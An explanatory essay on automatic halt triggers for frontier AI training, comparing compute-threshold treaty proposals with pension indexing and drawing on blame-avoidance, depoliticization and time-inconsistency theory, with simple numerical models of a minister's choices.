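# Blame avoidance and depoliticization as motives for automatic AI halt triggers

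## What is an automatic AI halt trigger?

An automatic AI halt trigger is a rule that stops the training of the most powerful AI systems once a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Legislators or treaty negotiators write the rule in advance, so that nobody has to decide at that point that training should stop. The halt is binding, applies either to all training or to a defined class of AI development, and lasts for a set time or until set conditions are met.

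Governments have used similar rules for decades in other fields, above all in public pensions. In some countries, benefits adjust automatically to life expectancy or wage growth, and parliament doesn't vote on each cut. Political scientists argue that these rules appeal to politicians because cutting pensions is unpopular, and an automatic mechanism makes the cuts without politicians having to "dirty their hands" (Weaver, 2011, *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*). A halt to AI training would also hurt people who are able to complain about it, so officials might like a trigger for the same reason. Whether a formula would make the halt easier to accept, or only shift the dispute to how the formula is drafted, depends a good deal on what goes into it.

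A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, shows the parts of an automatic halt trigger most clearly. MIRI staff argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction if companies build it before anyone knows how to control it. The full text of the treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) and again in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). No government has backed the treaty, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist. Other researchers have started to build on its limit on training, which is the starting point for both *The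 Closing Window* (2026) and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

### Training, compute and FLOP

A present-day AI model is mostly a list of numbers, hundreds of billions or more, called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that sets these numbers. A computer processes an enormous body of data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's output. Developers do most of this in one long run (pre-training), then refine the model in further runs (post-training). Frontier training is training at the largest current scale, and it takes thousands of specialised chips.

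"Compute" means the processing power used for AI. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single basic calculation. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish FLOP, the total number of calculations in a training run, from FLOPS, the number that a chip or cluster performs each second. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second when working at half their top speed in a low-precision number format. At that rate, they reach 10²² FLOP in a little over seven days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Frontier developers have far more than sixteen chips. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, the compute behind the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion over fourteen years, which works out at a factor of about four and a half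 each year.

A halt would therefore disrupt a very large investment. Companies have bought chips and built data centres to train the next model, and under a halt they could use them only for older models or other work. Investors have paid for the growth they expect from that next model. Users would keep the models they already have, since the MIRI draft leaves these running, but they would go without any benefits that better models might have brought, for instance in medicine. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead in AI. They accept these losses because they think the alternative carries a serious chance of extinction. But the losses would fall immediately on identifiable firms and shareholders, while the benefit would be the absence of a catastrophe.

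### The parts of the formula

The formula is the whole text of the trigger. It needs an indicator (what someone measures), a threshold (the value at which the rule fires), a measurer, a consequence, and an exit from the halt. It also needs a way for people to intervene, either by an override, which cancels the trigger's effect in one case, or by an amendment, which changes the formula permanently.

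The indicator in the MIRI draft is the total FLOP of a training run. Chips do more operations per second at lower numerical precision, so Scher and colleagues count either the raw operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. They define "training run" broadly to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large automated searches that update a model's parameters, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rule by calling the work something else.

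The agreement sets three thresholds for training compute. Anyone may train a model below 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need permission first, and their training is monitored. States must prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the prohibition starts at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers have released the weights of many of them openly. No government could recall those weights; it could at most stop people from using them to train stronger models.

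When the authors set the upper threshold, existing training runs already exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would therefore restrict training from the day the treaty came into force, so it resembles a standing cap on each training run more than a tripwire for a future event. A tripwire set at a level no company had reached would need all the same components.

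Scher and colleagues propose that an international Coalition Technical Body do the measuring, under an arrangement meant for countries that do not trust each other's figures. States report each run above 10²² FLOP to this body before it begins, and include the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing. Chip clusters larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, must be in declared facilities open to inspection, and the two governments also run their own separate verification.

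Under the draft, a run above 10²⁴ FLOP may not start, and a state that discovers one in progress must stop it and report it. The draft also contains a different kind of halt. If monitoring of a smaller, permitted run reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it judges that they are safe to continue. Political scientists call this discretion, because officials decide each case on its merits instead of applying a numerical threshold.

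The text is much vaguer about how the restrictions would end. The agreement has unlimited duration, although a single country can leave on twelve months' notice if it gives up or disables its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest what might justify lifting the restrictions: a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (the problems of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored development project. None of these conditions is numerical, so although a numerical limit would stop training, somebody would have to take responsibility for judging that it could resume. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes a more clearly defined rule, in which the compute limit rises once a certain condition is met, but a person or a body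 must still certify that it has been.

The United States and China hold most of the power to change the thresholds. They are the initial members of the Executive Council, which oversees the technical body, and each member can veto that body's decisions. The technical body proposes changes to the thresholds. Its head, the Director-General, can also change them immediately where delay would pose a security risk, but such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Amendments to the main text require both members to agree. Scher and colleagues present this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. It does provide that protection, but the same veto also lets either government block a permanent tightening.

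Carve-outs offer an easier way around the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold than changing it. The technical body may authorise them, including some for runs above the threshold, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General deems safe. A carve-out stands unless a Council member objects, whereas an emergency change to the threshold lapses unless the Council acts. A developer who wanted to train a large model would surely notice this and lobby over the definition of "medical technology" before lobbying over the threshold.

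### Why operations and not abilities

A limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, is a proxy for a limit on what the resulting model can do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that limiting capabilities directly would be ideal. But developers learn what a model can do after they have trained it, so if it turns out to be dangerous, the halt comes too late. They can estimate the FLOP of a run before it starts, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. FLOP roughly tracks capability, because models trained with more compute tend to be more able. Capability tests also require judgment, since it is often unclear what a given result should mean for policy, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) explain in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

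Pension designers face a similar choice. In *Social Security on Auto-Pilot*, Bosworth and Weaver (2011) distinguish triggers that respond to recorded data, such as last year's ratio of workers to retirees, from triggers that respond to forecasts. Recorded data fluctuate from year to year. Forecasts depend on assumptions, and politicians facing an election may be tempted to pressure the forecasters. A FLOP threshold only partly avoids this dilemma. FLOP is a hard count that is available ahead of time, but to settle on 10²⁴ someone has to guess how much compute a dangerous model needs. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows and that adopting its figure would be a gamble. It argues for a low number out of caution, just as a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake.

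Guesses about where to set the compute threshold differ by a factor of ten thousand. Scholefield and colleagues collected earlier proposals for international agreements and found a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP in one, 10²³ and 10²⁴ in others, and 10²⁵ in the campaign group PauseAI's.

The threshold also becomes outdated as researchers find ways to get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after *n* years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do what 3ⁿ × 10²⁴ FLOP did at the start. The gap between the threshold and DeepSeek-R1 would close in about fifteen months, which is less time than the treaty might need to come into force, and MIRI thinks the recent trend is even faster. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought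 a sevenfold saving by itself.

Scher and colleagues respond by letting the technical body revise the thresholds and by banning much of the research that would make training more efficient, with a list of approved techniques for every run above 10²² FLOP. This seems to me the most awkward feature of any compute trigger. A fixed threshold permits more capable models as training becomes more efficient, so officials must either keep revising it or restrict the research. Each revision is a new decision with winners and losers, and a large part of the formula's appeal was that it spared officials such decisions.

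### From alarm bell to fail-safe

Weaver ranks pension mechanisms by their degree of automaticity, meaning how hard it is for politicians to prevent the adjustment. The weakest mechanisms are "alarm bells", which ensure that a problem gets some attention but require little else. His example is the annual report in which the trustees of Social Security, the US public pension, call attention to its long-range shortfall. The government can do nothing in response and need not explain why. The strongest are "fail-safes", which take effect unless someone stops them. Stopping the best protected of these requires a legislative supermajority or something similarly difficult. Many mechanisms fall between these extremes. Weaver counts the Canada Pension Plan as a highly automatic fail-safe because contributions rise and benefit increases shrink when a review projects a shortfall, although the Cabinet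 can block the change by order.

The MIRI ban above 10²⁴ FLOP belongs near the strong end. On paper it is harder to stop than the Canadian rule, because one cabinet can block a Canadian adjustment, whereas Washington and Beijing must both accept a lasting rise in the AI threshold. The carve-outs weaken the ban somewhat, since one official can open them. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors decide each case, so the halt is not automatic. The default still favours stopping, because a run cannot begin if either inspector withholds a signature.

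In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues made a rival proposal that uses the same indicator in a very different way. Under their "conditional AI safety treaty", training above a compute threshold would trigger compulsory audits of the model and of the developer's security and governance. The AI safety institutes, public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would set and revise the threshold. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

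Crossing the conditional treaty's threshold forces an examination, and a bad finding obliges governments to act. But governments must halt only if a person judges the risk unacceptable, so under the definition used here the audit is automatic and the halt is discretionary. That matters more for the politics of blame than any difference in the numerical thresholds. A company that lost a model under the MIRI ban could complain about the formula, while under the conditional treaty it could complain about the institute that made the finding.

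### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have a binding automatic halt in force. The compute thresholds in EU and US rules trigger duties such as reporting, not a halt to training. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, but these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The summary of the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill that the advocacy group Future of Life Institute published on 4 December, notes that no federal law requires even a risk evaluation before a company releases an AI model.

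Some of the bills before Congress are strong. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported in September on a proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new federal department to police the industry. A permanent ban is a halt without a trigger, because it does not depend on any measurement. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three further proposals under consideration at the start of December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models at its discretion. Industry proposals have not gone further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legal "speed limits" on AI development but rejects a stop or a pause.

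The SAFE draft comes closest to a trigger. It would let CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, and compute is an obvious input to limit. Once set, such a limit could work much like a threshold, but an official would still have to decide to set it. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for eighteen months, while the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately.

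## Why would officials want a formula to decide?

Under the three regulatory proposals before Congress in December 2026, an official would decide whether to block a dangerous model, and its developer would know whom to complain about. An automatic trigger would spare the official that decision. Political scientists have studied why this is attractive in two overlapping fields. Scholars of blame avoidance ask how a politician who wants to keep her job escapes blame, while scholars of depoliticization ask how a government keeps steering a policy it appears to have given up. Their work leads to different expectations about what officials do once the formula is law.

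### Why losses count for more than gains

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care mainly about avoiding blame for unpopular actions, and less about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. Suppose a law takes $100 from each of 1,000 voters and gives $110 to each of another 1,000. The public gains $10,000 overall. But if a fifth of the losers change their vote over it and only a tenth of the winners do, the politician behind the law gains 100 votes and loses 200, so she would do better not to pass it.

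Voters also need somebody to tell them whom to blame, and a minister's opponents will readily do so. Weaver (2013) argues in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* that negative messages about opponents increasingly dominate American policymaking as well as election campaigns. Politicians like these messages because people pay more attention to them, and the usual result is stalemate. A minister considering an AI halt would therefore expect the other party to keep naming the firms that lost money, whatever it privately thought of the risk.

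Weaver's 1986 article describes several strategies that politicians adopt under this pressure. For example, an official facing demands for a halt could limit the agenda by keeping the question from reaching the cabinet, find a scapegoat by blaming a predecessor for letting the industry grow so fast, pass the buck by handing the matter to a regulator, or jump on the bandwagon by dropping her objections once a halt becomes popular.

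These strategies also lead politicians to give up the power to decide, even where deciding would let them claim credit. Weaver calls this a surrender of discretion, and it is the policy effect that matters most for triggers. A trigger combines two of the strategies on his list. It limits the agenda, because no vote on the halt takes place when the threshold is crossed, and it passes the buck to whoever wrote the formula, perhaps years earlier.

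The blame-avoidance argument holds only if officials expect a halt to lose them more support than it wins. After a serious accident, with most voters demanding that training stop, a president might well prefer to sign the order publicly. A minister who has a safe seat or is about to retire also has little to fear from ordering an unpopular halt. Blame avoidance therefore gives officials a reason to want a trigger mostly for halts that they think they may need and expect somebody powerful to resent.

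### The puzzle of indexed benefits

The best-known evidence of officials giving up discretion comes from the indexing of benefits, which means raising them automatically in line with inflation. By 1988, programmes that made up more than a third of the US federal budget had indexing provisions, and Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, asked why legislators had agreed to this.

Indexing pensions to inflation looks like a mistake by legislators. If prices rise by 5% a year, a fixed monthly pension of $1,000 buys after three years only what $864 bought at the start. Legislators can then vote for an increase, ideally in an election year, and pensioners will thank them for restoring what inflation took away. Indexing tends to keep such votes off the agenda because the pension rises automatically, so no legislator can take credit for the increase.

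Weaver argues that legislators often gave up the credit because they worried more about blame for unpopular decisions and outcomes. He tested this on debates over six policies: the minimum wage, income tax brackets, Social Security pensions, food stamps, support for milk prices and the salaries of members of Congress. Congressional pay is probably the easiest to understand. If a member votes to raise her own salary, her opponent can use the vote in an advertisement, but an automatic raise requires no vote. The tax brackets are a stranger case, because legislators who indexed them gave up both extra revenue and the chance to return some of it. When brackets stay fixed, inflation pushes people into higher ones, the government collects more, and Congress can later give some of the money back and call it a tax cut.

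Weaver found that politicians' efforts to avoid blame also shaped the effects of indexing after programmes adopted it, and that these effects varied substantially between programmes. A halt formula may not run undisturbed, because legislators who vote for it to avoid blame will still want to avoid blame when they draft its exceptions and when constituents ask for new ones.

Indexing a pension gives people a small, regular gain, whereas an AI halt imposes a large, sudden loss. Legislators who index a pension run little risk that pensioners will blame them for it. Automatic pension cuts are a closer parallel, though Weaver warns that such mechanisms are vulnerable to erosion.

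Legislators may also index a policy for reasons unrelated to blame. *The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same*, a chapter on automatic indexing in US tax and benefit law, discusses the possibility that indexing keeps a policy constant, by some measure, while circumstances change. A legislator who likes today's policy might index it so that it lasts until someone passes a new law, and she may be happy to take the blame for it.

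This second motive would produce a different AI trigger. To hold the policy constant as training became more efficient, a drafter could index the threshold so that it fell each year without a new vote. If the compute needed for training fell threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would drop to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. However, statisticians calculate inflation indexes from prices they collect in shops, while the threefold figure is an estimate of a trend that is hard to measure. Lobbyists would soon try to influence whoever published the estimate.

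### Three ways to avoid blame

Weaver's strategies form a rather loose list. Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, sorted the methods of blame avoidance into three groups, which Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, define as follows:

- Presentational strategies are attempts to change what the public thinks, through spin, excuses or arguments that the policy was justified.
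- Agency strategies limit an officeholder's formal responsibility, for example by delegating a task to another body.
- Policy strategies rely on policies or procedures that remove discretion, or that attract as little criticism as possible for some other reason.

An automatic trigger is an almost pure policy strategy because its purpose is to remove discretion. But the complete formula usually includes an agency strategy too. In the MIRI draft treaty, the threshold removes discretion and a technical body takes over the measuring. The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues relies much more on the agency strategy. A minister who then explains on television that the threshold left her no choice is also using a presentational strategy.

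Officials can make excuses before or after a scandal breaks, but their agency and policy strategies must already be in place to deflect blame. Once the story is in the newspapers, Hood and colleagues argue, officeholders have to rely largely on presentation. A government that waits for an alarming AI model before drafting a trigger therefore misses most of the protection, since people will know which model the threshold was written to stop and who wrote it.

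Hood and colleagues also studied how officials respond once criticism arrives. They expected officeholders to deny at first that there was a problem, then admit the problem but deny responsibility for it, and admit both only under sustained pressure. After an AI halt, denying the problem is almost impossible because an idle data centre is so visible. An automatic trigger is meant to make it easier to deny responsibility, since the minister can agree that the halt is painful but say that the formula caused it.

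Hood and colleagues tested whether officeholders behave this way by tracking newspaper blame for about 100 days in each of two British exam scandals. In Scotland in 2000, a new qualification, a merger of exam boards and a new computer system left 16,748 of roughly 147,000 candidates with missing or incomplete results. In England in 2002, the heads of the exam boards were accused of moving the grade boundaries, and regrading eventually raised the overall results of 1,945 candidates. Separate public bodies ran the exams in both countries, so ministers already had an agency strategy for deflecting blame. Yet in both cases they admitted the problem and their responsibility for it within two to three weeks. The chief executive of the Scottish exam authority left within days, and the chair of the English regulator left after an inquiry reported, but Estelle Morris, the Education Secretary in London,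 resigned too.

The retreat fitted the predicted stages only loosely. More usefully for AI, the study casts doubt on the idea that delegation can protect ministers in parliamentary systems from criticism for operational failures. This finding applies most directly to a trigger that misfires, because an exam fiasco is a mistake, whereas a correct halt would be the intended result of a rule. If the technical body overcounted a run's FLOP and stopped a harmless medical model, the minister would be in roughly the same position as the Scottish education minister in August 2000.

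Fear of blame can have good effects. Hood argues in *The Blame Game* that blaming can help to pin down who is responsible for what. Officials who fear blame may also write clearer procedures. An AI regulator worried about criticism might define "training run" with great care, and companies would benefit from the clarity even if she did it to protect herself.

The same thought causes trouble for the theory, as Boerbaitz points out in a review of *The Blame Game*. To show that an official acted to avoid blame, a researcher must either uncover the official's real motives or guess at them from the consequences. Officials rarely admit to wanting to avoid blame, and most arrangements that help them do so have a respectable justification. Hood replies that researchers may not have to choose between the two motives, because the same act may deflect blame and also improve how an organisation works.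 That is fair, but it means we could infer very little about a government's motives from its adoption of an AI trigger.

The details of the formula would be better evidence of motive. A government worried about blame would probably prefer a start date after the next election, a measuring body well separated from the ministry, and exemptions for the companies that object most strongly. The main alternative explanation for self-binding is that a government wants to reassure foreign rivals that it will keep its word. Such a government would make the formula hard to amend and accept fewer exemptions. Politicians who wanted today's level of caution to last would index the threshold. Real drafts will mix these features, but a researcher could at least ask which of them the drafters gave up last.

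### Keeping control at one remove

Blame-avoidance theory concerns what officials hope to escape, but the British political economist Peter Burnham was more interested in what governments keep. In 2001 he described depoliticization as a form of statecraft that places "at one remove the political character of decision-making". *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2025) calls this definition foundational. Governments move unpopular decisions to where voters see them less clearly and cannot easily hold anyone to account, but the decisions remain political.

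Burnham's original case was British economic policy under New Labour, the Labour governments that took office in 1997. They made the Bank of England independent, so that its officials set interest rates to meet the Treasury's inflation target. They also adopted a "golden rule" that limited borrowing to what the government invested. Wamsley traces the idea of restraining politicians with rules and independent experts to the 1970s, when economists argued that self-interested politicians stimulate the economy before elections and leave the damage for later.

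Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, argues that governments that distance themselves from contested decisions may increase their political control. For example, a Chancellor of the Exchequer who sets interest rates herself must answer every month to people with mortgages. If she sets only the inflation target and leaves rates to the Bank of England, the Bank's officials raise rates when prices rise too fast, mortgage holders complain to the Bank, and she still gets the low inflation she wanted. She no longer controls each decision, but she still chooses the goal and can pursue it with less blame.

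The MIRI draft would leave its two leading governments in a similar position. A fixed limit would block any company's training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China would give up only the routine work of refusing developers, because their vetoes would let them keep the power to decide how much compute is too much. Under blame-avoidance theory, we would expect officials to avoid intervening in a formula once they have adopted it, but on Burnham's account they stay involved and use whichever controls attract the least attention.

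Burnham suggests that "depoliticization" can describe simple offloading to an arm's-length body, an entire regime of governing, or the methods by which state managers make discipline and austerity appear to come from outside. The third use fits a halt trigger best, but the depoliticized policies in this literature often imposed market discipline on the public, through high interest rates or tight budgets. An AI halt would impose discipline on some of the richest companies in the world, which own large platforms and can afford lawyers, lobbyists and advertising. They would tell voters which politicians wrote the formula, making it harder for officials to keep the decision out of sight.

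Buller and Flinders (2005), in *The domestic origins of depoliticisation in the area of British economic policy*, complain that Burnham gave a better account of how depoliticization worked than of why governments adopted it. Burnham had pointed to changes in the international financial system, and they argue that domestic factors belong in the explanation too. The same question arises for AI. A government might accept a trigger because other countries insist on one, or because its own ministers want to escape an argument at home. It's not obvious that governments with these different motives would tolerate the same inconvenience later.

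### Three tactics

Flinders and Buller (2006) tried to clarify a concept that people were using very loosely. *Depoliticisation* separates the general principle from the three tactics that governments choose from and the tools they use to carry them out.

With the institutional tactic, politicians set broad goals and leave particular decisions to appointed officials outside their direct control. Central bank independence is the standard example. For AI, it would mean a licensing agency that decides case by case which runs may go ahead.

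The rule-based tactic builds an explicit rule into policy to limit politicians' discretion. New Labour's golden rule is an example, as is a compute threshold. A politician can say that she is only applying the rule, and unlike an agency, a rule has no director whom a parliamentary committee can summon. People still have to take measurements, interpret terms such as "training run" and grant exemptions, so the rule-based tactic nearly always involves some of the institutional tactic too.

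Preference-shaping, the least tangible of the three, means persuading people that politics cannot change an issue, so that they do not expect the government to act. Wamsley describes how the centrist "Third Way" governments of the 1990s and 2000s, including New Labour, presented globalisation as an unavoidable constraint on economic policy. On this view, investors would punish any other policy, so there was little point in voting for one.

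Preference-shaping could work for or against an AI halt. An official might say that the science dictates a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, although the people who chose that number admit that nobody knows where the danger starts. A politician who opposes any halt can say that AI progress is inevitable and that any country which stops will fall behind. That claim also takes the choice out of politics, without an agency or a rule. In many countries, an automatic trigger would therefore replace politicians' avoidance of the subject rather than an open debate among them about the pros and cons of frontier training.

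Politicians can also change the rules they adopt. Wamsley notes that British governments frequently break or adjust their own fiscal rules, though the rules remain central to fiscal policy. Several scholars he cites think that appealing to discipline and credibility matters more politically than the limit itself. A Chancellor can cite the rule to refuse a colleague money, then rewrite it when she needs money herself. Ministers could treat a compute threshold the same way, citing it to a small developer but exempting a national champion on questionable medical grounds.

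### Is government the wrong place to look?

In their chapter *Rethinking depoliticisation*, Wood and Flinders (2022, first printed in 2015) object that this research looks almost entirely at governments. An issue can also leave politics when journalists, companies and campaign groups stop discussing it, or when people come to talk about it as fate. They want scholars to study these societal and discursive changes alongside what ministers do, and they draw on disciplines beyond the study of governance.

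For AI the objection has some force. Companies and researchers did much to turn a political question (how much risk should the public accept?) into a technical one (how many FLOP?), without any minister needing to design the change. A scholar who looked only at formal delegation would begin when a government adopts the threshold, after engineers had already chosen the unit of measurement.

Burnham was not persuaded, and in his chapter in the same book he warns that expansive uses of the term often lack analytical force and end in the bland assertion that "depoliticisation is everywhere". He has a point. If silence, fatalism, a central bank and a compute threshold all count as depoliticization, the word no longer helps anyone predict which governments will adopt a trigger. The narrower version is more useful for that purpose, while the broader one helps explain why governments never consider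 some options.

Wamsley criticises both sides. Burnham draws on Open Marxism, a school that treats the state as one part of capitalist social relations. Wamsley argues that, to the extent that Burnham relies on it, he cannot distinguish a particular act of depoliticization from the general needs of a capitalist state, so almost any policy could count as an example. The rival approach, which Wamsley associates with the political scientist Colin Hay, treats depoliticization as a political choice but covers only tactics and tools. In his view, neither approach explains the broad backlash against government by experts, in which populists of the left and right have brought technical questions back into open politics. He draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci to explain the backlash as a symptom of a wider crisis of representation.

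A formula that hides an AI halt decision from voters may work for years and then become a grievance itself, partly because it hid the decision. This could happen even if the Gramscian part of the argument is wrong. The prospect makes the formula less useful to an official who wants to avoid controversy, whether or not voters would be right to object.

### A minister decides whether to override

An example with invented numbers shows how the blame argument works and how easily it can fail. A minister's advisers tell her that the next round of frontier training carries a 10% chance of disaster. A disaster would bring her 100 units of blame, so her expected blame from doing nothing is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. Ordering a halt would certainly bring her 20 units, because the companies and their investors would be furious. If she cares only about blame, she doesn't order the halt.

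Now suppose a trigger stops training without her. She still gets a share *s* of the 20 units of blame, because she could have cancelled the halt. If she overrides the trigger and the disaster then happens, she gets 1.5 times the usual blame, or 150 units, because she overruled a public warning. The expected blame for an override is therefore 0.1 × 150 = 15. She lets the halt stand when 20*s* is less than 15, that is, when *s* is below 0.75.

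| Situation | Blame if training stops | Expected blame if training continues | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 20 | 10 | Orders no halt |
| Trigger fires, *s* = 0.3 | 6 | 15 | Lets the halt stand |
| Trigger fires, *s* = 0.9 | 18 | 15 | Overrides it |

The danger and the minister's opinion of it are the same in all three rows. The trigger changes the outcome by changing which choice requires her to act. Without it, she must act to stop training, but once it has fired, she must act to restart training, and the override is attributed to her.

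Without a trigger, the minister orders a halt to training only if she puts the chance of disaster above 20%. With a trigger, she lets an automatic halt stand if she puts the chance above 12% when *s* is 0.9, or above 4% when *s* is 0.3. The more blame the trigger deflects, the less worried she has to be to accept a halt.

The result depends heavily on *s*, which can only be estimated from evidence on how people actually assign blame. It depends just as much on the extra blame for an override. If voters treated an override like any other decision to allow training, the multiplier would be 1 and the minister would let the halt stand only when *s* was below 0.5. If they doubled the blame, she would let it stand at any *s* below 1, even if the formula deflected almost none of the blame for the halt. A trigger can thus work either by making the halt look like nobody's decision or by increasing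 the minister's blame for an override. Drafters who doubt that voters will forgive a minister for a halt could still require her to publish her reasons for an override.

The minister expects 10 units of blame without a trigger and 20*s* with one if she lets the halt stand, so she gains from having the trigger only when *s* is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the halt would hold once it had begun, but a minister who thought only of her own blame would not have voted for the trigger. At 0.9, the trigger raises her expected blame from 10 to 15. She might still vote for it if she expected a successor to be in office when it fired, because she could take credit for doing something about AI while the successor faced the companies.

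The example also assumes that a halt removes the danger completely. Suppose it only halves the chance of disaster, to 5%, and voters would still give her the full 100 units if disaster struck during the halt. She then expects 20*s* + 5 units if she lets the halt stand, and she does so only when *s* is below 0.5. The model also leaves out any immediate reward for an override, such as gratitude from the industry, and any immediate anger from people who wanted the halt, either of which could change her decision in a close case.

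The figure of 100 units is the most doubtful. It holds only if the disaster happens while the minister is still around to take the blame. If there is only an even chance of that, the expected blame for an override falls from 15 to 7.5, and she lets the halt stand only when *s* is below 0.375. The figure also holds only if there are voters left to blame her. There would be none in the extinction scenario that leads MIRI's staff to want a ban, so she would override the halt, however small her share of the anger, unless she cared about the disaster itself.

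## Could a treaty shield a government from its own AI industry?

A minister who does care about the disaster may want an automatic trigger because she expects to give way later. She might believe today that training should stop at a certain threshold, but suspect that she or her successor will let it continue once a company gets there. Restricting one's own future choices like this is called self-binding, and it is the main alternative to blame avoidance as an explanation for automatic rules. A minister who is binding herself wants the halt to be hard to cancel and may not mind if voters know she chose it, whereas one avoiding blame wants it to look like nobody's decision.

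### Why a sensible government breaks its promises

Economists' standard account of how this happens comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which argued that even a government that makes the best available choice at every moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. Its simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else. But they know that once there are enough houses, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build there, and the army's engineers end up building the dams.

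Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best when the government makes it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, the public gains most if any firm may copy it, but fewer people would invent drugs if they expected the government to allow copying.

Kydland and Prescott set out the logic in a model with two periods. Call the government's policies in the two periods π₁ and π₂, the public's decisions x₁ and x₂, and the overall result for society S. People choose x₁ partly in the light of the π₂ they expect. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given, and adjusts π₂ until a further change would bring no gain:

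∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

A government that chose its whole plan at the start would include one more term:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term measures how much the later policy changes what people do earlier, multiplied by how much that change matters to society. In the flood plain example, it is the effect of expected dams on house building. The term is zero only if people ignore future policy or if their early decisions make no difference to society. In those cases, the government can safely decide when the time comes.

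The official in Kydland and Prescott's example weighs the whole future when she approves the dams, so short-sightedness is not the cause. She leaves out only how expecting her decision affected where people chose to live years ago, because they have already chosen and nothing makes her count that effect.

### A halt after the data centres are built

An AI halt could fail in the same way. Suppose a government favours a halt at a threshold that no company has yet reached. Crossing it would take a new kind of data centre, which companies would have to start building two years ahead. They would gain 30 units from building if they could then train past the threshold, and lose 100 if the government stopped them.

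The table gives invented figures for the country as a whole. The country would lose 25 units if a foreign rival carried on alone, and 35 from idle data centres. Training past the threshold would bring 50 units of growth and 90 units of expected harm.

| What the companies do | What the government does at the threshold | Result if the country would stop alone | Result if a treaty stops the rival too |
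|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build | Halts training | −25 | 0 |
| Build | Halts training | −60 | −35 |
| Build | Lets them train | −40 | −40 |

Without a treaty, the government prefers a halt two years ahead, because halting then yields −25 and training yields −40. Once the companies have built, halting yields −60, so the government lets them train. The companies can foresee this, so they build, and the country ends up at −40 even though nobody lobbied and the government never changed its mind about the danger.

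Lobbying would add to the pressure, since by then the companies would have more employees in more districts. An election might also bring in a government that never wanted the halt. Both would change what the government wants, whereas Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even if the government's aims stay the same.

A treaty commitment helps by penalizing the government for giving way. Without the treaty, the government would be 20 units better off giving way than halting once the companies had built, so any penalty above 20 would make halting the better choice. If the companies foresee this, they don't build, and the government never incurs the penalty. The companies don't need to be certain of a halt to stay out. With 30 units to gain if there is no halt and 100 to lose if there is, they shouldn't build if they think a halt is more than 23% likely. But data centres have other uses, such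 as running older models, which would reduce the loss. If the companies would lose only 20 units, they would build unless they thought a halt was at least 60% likely.

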